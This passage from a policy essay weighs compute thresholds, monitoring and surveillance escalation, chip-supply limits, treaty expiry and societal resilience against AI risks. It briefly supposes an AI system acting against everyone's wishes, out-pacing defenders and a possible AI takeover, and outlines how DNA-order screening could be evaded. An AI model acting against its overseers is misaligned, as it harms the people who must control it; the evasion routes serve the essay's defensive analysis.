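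All these rates are for training. The tenfold yearly fall in price that Patel assumed for surveillance is for running a finished model, which a threshold on training doesn't restrict. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on a few. The best downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

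### A threshold already under pressure

The first American thresholds are already too high to cover some leading models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI safety, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, outside the rules.

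So within a year of the law's passage, one of its supporters wanted a threshold ten times lower. David Sacks had objected to that figure a few days earlier. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that it would burden smaller developers and is about 100 times below the 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models. McCandlish's figures weaken the second point, because some models near the frontier evidently took less than a tenth of what Sacks assumed, but they don't address the burden on smaller developers. The lower threshold would apply to more companies, as critics of thresholds had predicted.

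The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for international agreements based on monitoring computing power. One reply pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations, so the damage to such agreements depends on how much computing power the most dangerous abilities require. Another reply concluded that secret projects would be easier than treaty designers had assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

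### From data centres to researchers

Peter Barnett works at MIRI and wants governments to keep the option of strict limits, so he has no reason to exaggerate how intrusive they would become. Yet the remedies he describes for a weakening threshold are far-reaching. Governments could lower the number of chips that people may keep unmonitored. If developers learned to split a training run among many small sites, internet providers could search their customers' traffic for signs of it. Officials could interview AI researchers, as under the draft treaty, and intelligence agencies could look for anyone the other measures missed.

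If somebody trained a dangerous model, inspectors would also have to watch the chips that could run it, because nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. Once AI systems can do AI research, interviewing human researchers will reveal much less.

The number of people under observation would grow at each step. At the false-alarm rate that produced five innocent suspects among the leading companies' technical staff, watching everyone who attends the main AI conferences would produce 70, and watching 10 million people who know the basics of the field would produce 10,000. Searching internet traffic would affect every customer, including people who know nothing about training AI. Barnett thinks governing AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a dangerous model. The alternative would be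 to watch what people do on their own computers, which comes close to the High-tech Panopticon.

### Whether governments widen a failing control

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, think this escalation is a reason to choose a different approach from the start. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call restriction brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, and one discovery that made training cheaper could defeat it. They expect rivals to match the leading models within months. To stop dangerous abilities from spreading, governments would then have to restrict models that anyone can download, license new ones, and perhaps limit where researchers may go. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restriction to say in advance which of these measures they would refuse.

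That is a fair demand, and Barnett's list of remedies does not meet it. But Kapoor and Narayanan go too far when they write that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, because training a leading model still takes thousands of chips from very few factories. Their point is much stronger for models that people have already downloaded.

Kapoor and Narayanan's historical examples also show that governments don't always escalate. The United States once restricted the export of encryption software, proposed that the government should always have a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his own encryption program. These controls were easier to maintain when encryption needed expensive machines. Once personal computers could do it, the government could have tried to inspect everyone's computer, but courts and officials rolled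 the restrictions back instead. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the first version of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions online, but the law that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. But Kapoor and Narayanan also note that terrorist attacks with dynamite helped to expand the FBI's surveillance.

Nuclear inspection widened after inspectors missed Iraq's secret enrichment work, but more than thirty years later inspectors still look only for nuclear activities.

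A government whose threshold is becoming less effective can therefore watch more people or let the agreement lapse. Because the requirement is falling, a narrow agreement is very likely to be temporary, but it is less certain to end in total surveillance. Letting controls lapse was a good outcome for encryption, which mostly protects people, but it would be a worse one for models that help to make pathogens. Governments would be much more likely to choose surveillance after a disaster, so an agreement that prevented one might also prevent some surveillance.

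### How long a ban could last

Some of the strongest supporters of a ban agree that it could not be permanent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI want governments to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere. But they answer no in "Can a monitoring regime last forever?", on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect that researchers will eventually find much cheaper methods, or that a rogue actor will get around the ban. They guess that keeping humanity at its present level of ability forever would require "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities", and they would oppose doing so even if it didn't.

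Yudkowsky and Soares's second answer is that a ban can stay narrow if it begins soon, because few companies supply advanced chips. In *How would stopping everyone be possible without installing spyware on every computer?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that governments could close some enormous data centres and stop production of the most advanced AI chips without most people noticing. They add that this was already harder in 2025 than it would have been in 2020 or 2023.

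They want to use the time to make people cleverer through biotechnology, which would take decades, so that future researchers could build superintelligence safely at the first attempt. By the formula above, a ban that let people keep 16 H100s would last 24 years only if the computing requirement fell by a factor of 1.2 or less each year. At the threefold rate, after twenty years a single H100 could do the training in about three seconds. No trend is likely to continue that far, but a much slower one would still end the ban early. Their plan therefore depends on restricting research as well as chips, so inspectors would have to watch researchers for a generation.

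Other proposals aim for a shorter delay. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest that companies disclose how they use their computing power and independent auditors check the disclosures. Companies would then shift most of that computing power from making AI more capable to serving customers and doing safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping the share used to make AI more capable at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this delay is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use the year to set up something more durable.

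### Limits on the chip supply

Controlling production is the least intrusive way to slow the drift, because inspectors would watch factories instead of everyone who owns a chip. Barnett recommends keeping the supply chain concentrated and having small users rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips. New chips could also be built to work only if they transmit their location.

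Suppose, with invented figures, that unmonitored owners' computing power grows by half each year, while the amount needed for a given result falls to a third. Their effective capacity then grows 4.5-fold a year, or about 1,800-fold in five years. If production limits kept them from buying new chips and a tenth of their old ones failed each year, it would grow 2.7-fold a year, or about 140-fold in five years. After five years, they would have less than a tenth of the capacity they would have had without the limits. That is a large reduction for little surveillance, but their capacity would still grow because production limits don't stop methods from improving.

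### Fixed scope and expiry dates

An agreement could also fix its own scope by guaranteeing that inspectors will never examine anyone with 16 chips or fewer, and that they may use what they find only to enforce the limits on AI. The guarantee would stop the monitoring from spreading, but it would also limit protection to about four years at the threefold rate, or two at the tenfold rate.

If governments broke the guarantee by lowering the exemption from 16 chips to one, they would have to watch everyone who owned two or more such chips. By the same formula, the protection would last only two and a half years longer at the threefold rate, and a little over one year longer at the tenfold rate. This is a good reason to write the exemption into the treaty and use the time it allows, rather than plan on lowering it later.

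Whether monitoring stays narrow also depends on the exact wording of the agreement. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the US law behind the NSA's telephone programme, covered records "relevant to" an investigation, and the secret court accepted that this could mean the records of most of the country. A rule stated as a number of chips is much harder to reinterpret, although negotiators would still have to define what counts as a chip.

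Section 215 also had an expiry date, but Congress renewed it several times while the public knew nothing about the bulk collection. When it was due to expire again in 2015, two years after Snowden's leaks, supporters needed a new vote, and Congress ended the bulk collection. The expiry date helped only after voters knew what their representatives were renewing. An AI agreement could therefore require inspectors to publish, before each renewal vote, how many people and sites they had examined.

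But an expiry date can end a limit that people still need. New START's limits on long-range nuclear weapons expired in 2026 without a replacement. A renewal vote could also come just after an attack, when few legislators would want to be responsible for ending an inspection.

### Repairing software before an attack

Gaining time helps only if people use it. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to prioritise resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whoever causes it. Bostrom's idea of developing protective technologies first has a similar aim, but much of Kapoor and Narayanan's programme is ordinary maintenance.

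The main example is computer security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds took down major shopping sites. Software companies dealt with this without restricting computers. They began paying outsiders who reported flaws, a practice known as bug bounties, and got better at sending out fixes. They also tested their programs with fuzzers, which automatically feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Although anyone can download them, they have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems.

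AI can strengthen these methods. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Kapoor and Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes how Google added language models to its fuzzing tools. Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that the main defences have to be outside the AI model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell marketing from fraud, but an email filter can detect a suspicious message and a browser can block the fake website it links to.

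The weakest places are schools, hospitals, power grids and small public offices. Suppose an AI system finds a flaw in a day, the software company repairs it in a week, and a hospital takes 60 days to install the patch. Nearly all the delay is at the hospital, so finding flaws faster would hardly help. A technician who installed patches within ten days would remove most of the risk. If old equipment can't take the patch, the hospital can disconnect it from the network and keep backups.

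Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and the few months they expect it to gain could be enough in this example. If defenders had a new model 90 days before attackers did, the hospital could fix the flaws the model found in its first three weeks. Defenders would need a similar head start with each new model.

### Slowing an engineered disease

Someone who wants to start an epidemic needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as instructions, so Kapoor and Narayanan would add checks at the stages after someone has the instructions. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the DNA of known pathogens, and ask who the customer is before sending anything that matches. Governments could track dangerous materials and pay trusted experts to look for ways around the checks.

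Screening DNA orders works only if nearly every supplier does it. If 95 companies out of 100 screen their orders, an attacker needs to find only one of the other five. An attacker could also split a sequence among several suppliers, so companies would have to compare orders. Or he could design a sequence that resembles nothing on the screening list, so companies would have to predict what unfamiliar sequences do. Machines that make DNA in the user's own laboratory would need similar checks built in.

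DNA screening is targeted monitoring: it checks orders at a chokepoint against a fairly short list of forbidden sequences. Kapoor and Narayanan present resilience as an alternative to restriction, but in biology the two overlap. Screening differs from restrictions on AI because it covers a purchase that very few people ever make, and cheaper AI does not by itself make that purchase unnecessary.

Defences can also limit the damage after a release. If each infected person infects R others, an outbreak shrinks once precautions prevent more than 1 − 1/R of those infections, or two-thirds if R is 3. Air filters that prevented 40 per cent of infections, together with masks that prevented half of the rest, would reduce R from 3 to 0.9. Both measures would work against a new pathogen, without anyone needing to know who had made it. Testing sewage for unfamiliar genetic material could help warn people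 earlier to put on masks.

### Threats that defences cannot meet

By the same arithmetic, these defences would not stop a much more contagious disease. If R = 10, people would have to prevent more than 90 per cent of infections, and with the filters and masks in the example, each patient would still infect three others. A pathogen that spread undetected for months before it killed could infect most of the world before anyone reacted. Vaccines might come too late to stop either disease.

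Some weapons exploit almost no weakness that defenders could fix. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass and a battery, shelters and scattered cities would save some people, but no fix would stop the explosion. Bostrom's safe first strike scenario is different, because states could defend against it by making their own weapons harder to destroy.

People disagree most about AI that acts against everyone's wishes. In their earlier essay, Kapoor and Narayanan call such a catastrophe speculative, and expect secure software and protected infrastructure to help against it too. These defences could plausibly help against an AI system about as capable as the people and programs defending against it. Yudkowsky and Soares fear a far more capable system that could find new flaws faster than anyone could repair them. If they are right, the defences would have to work the first time, against methods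 nobody had foreseen.

Resilience also depends on governments doing many routine tasks well. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American record is poor, because legislators have to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of local bodies have to follow instructions. A president can restrict a few companies with one order, which makes restriction tempting even where it works less well. A hospital that can't afford a technician will remain vulnerable to attack however much time an agreement gives it to prepare.
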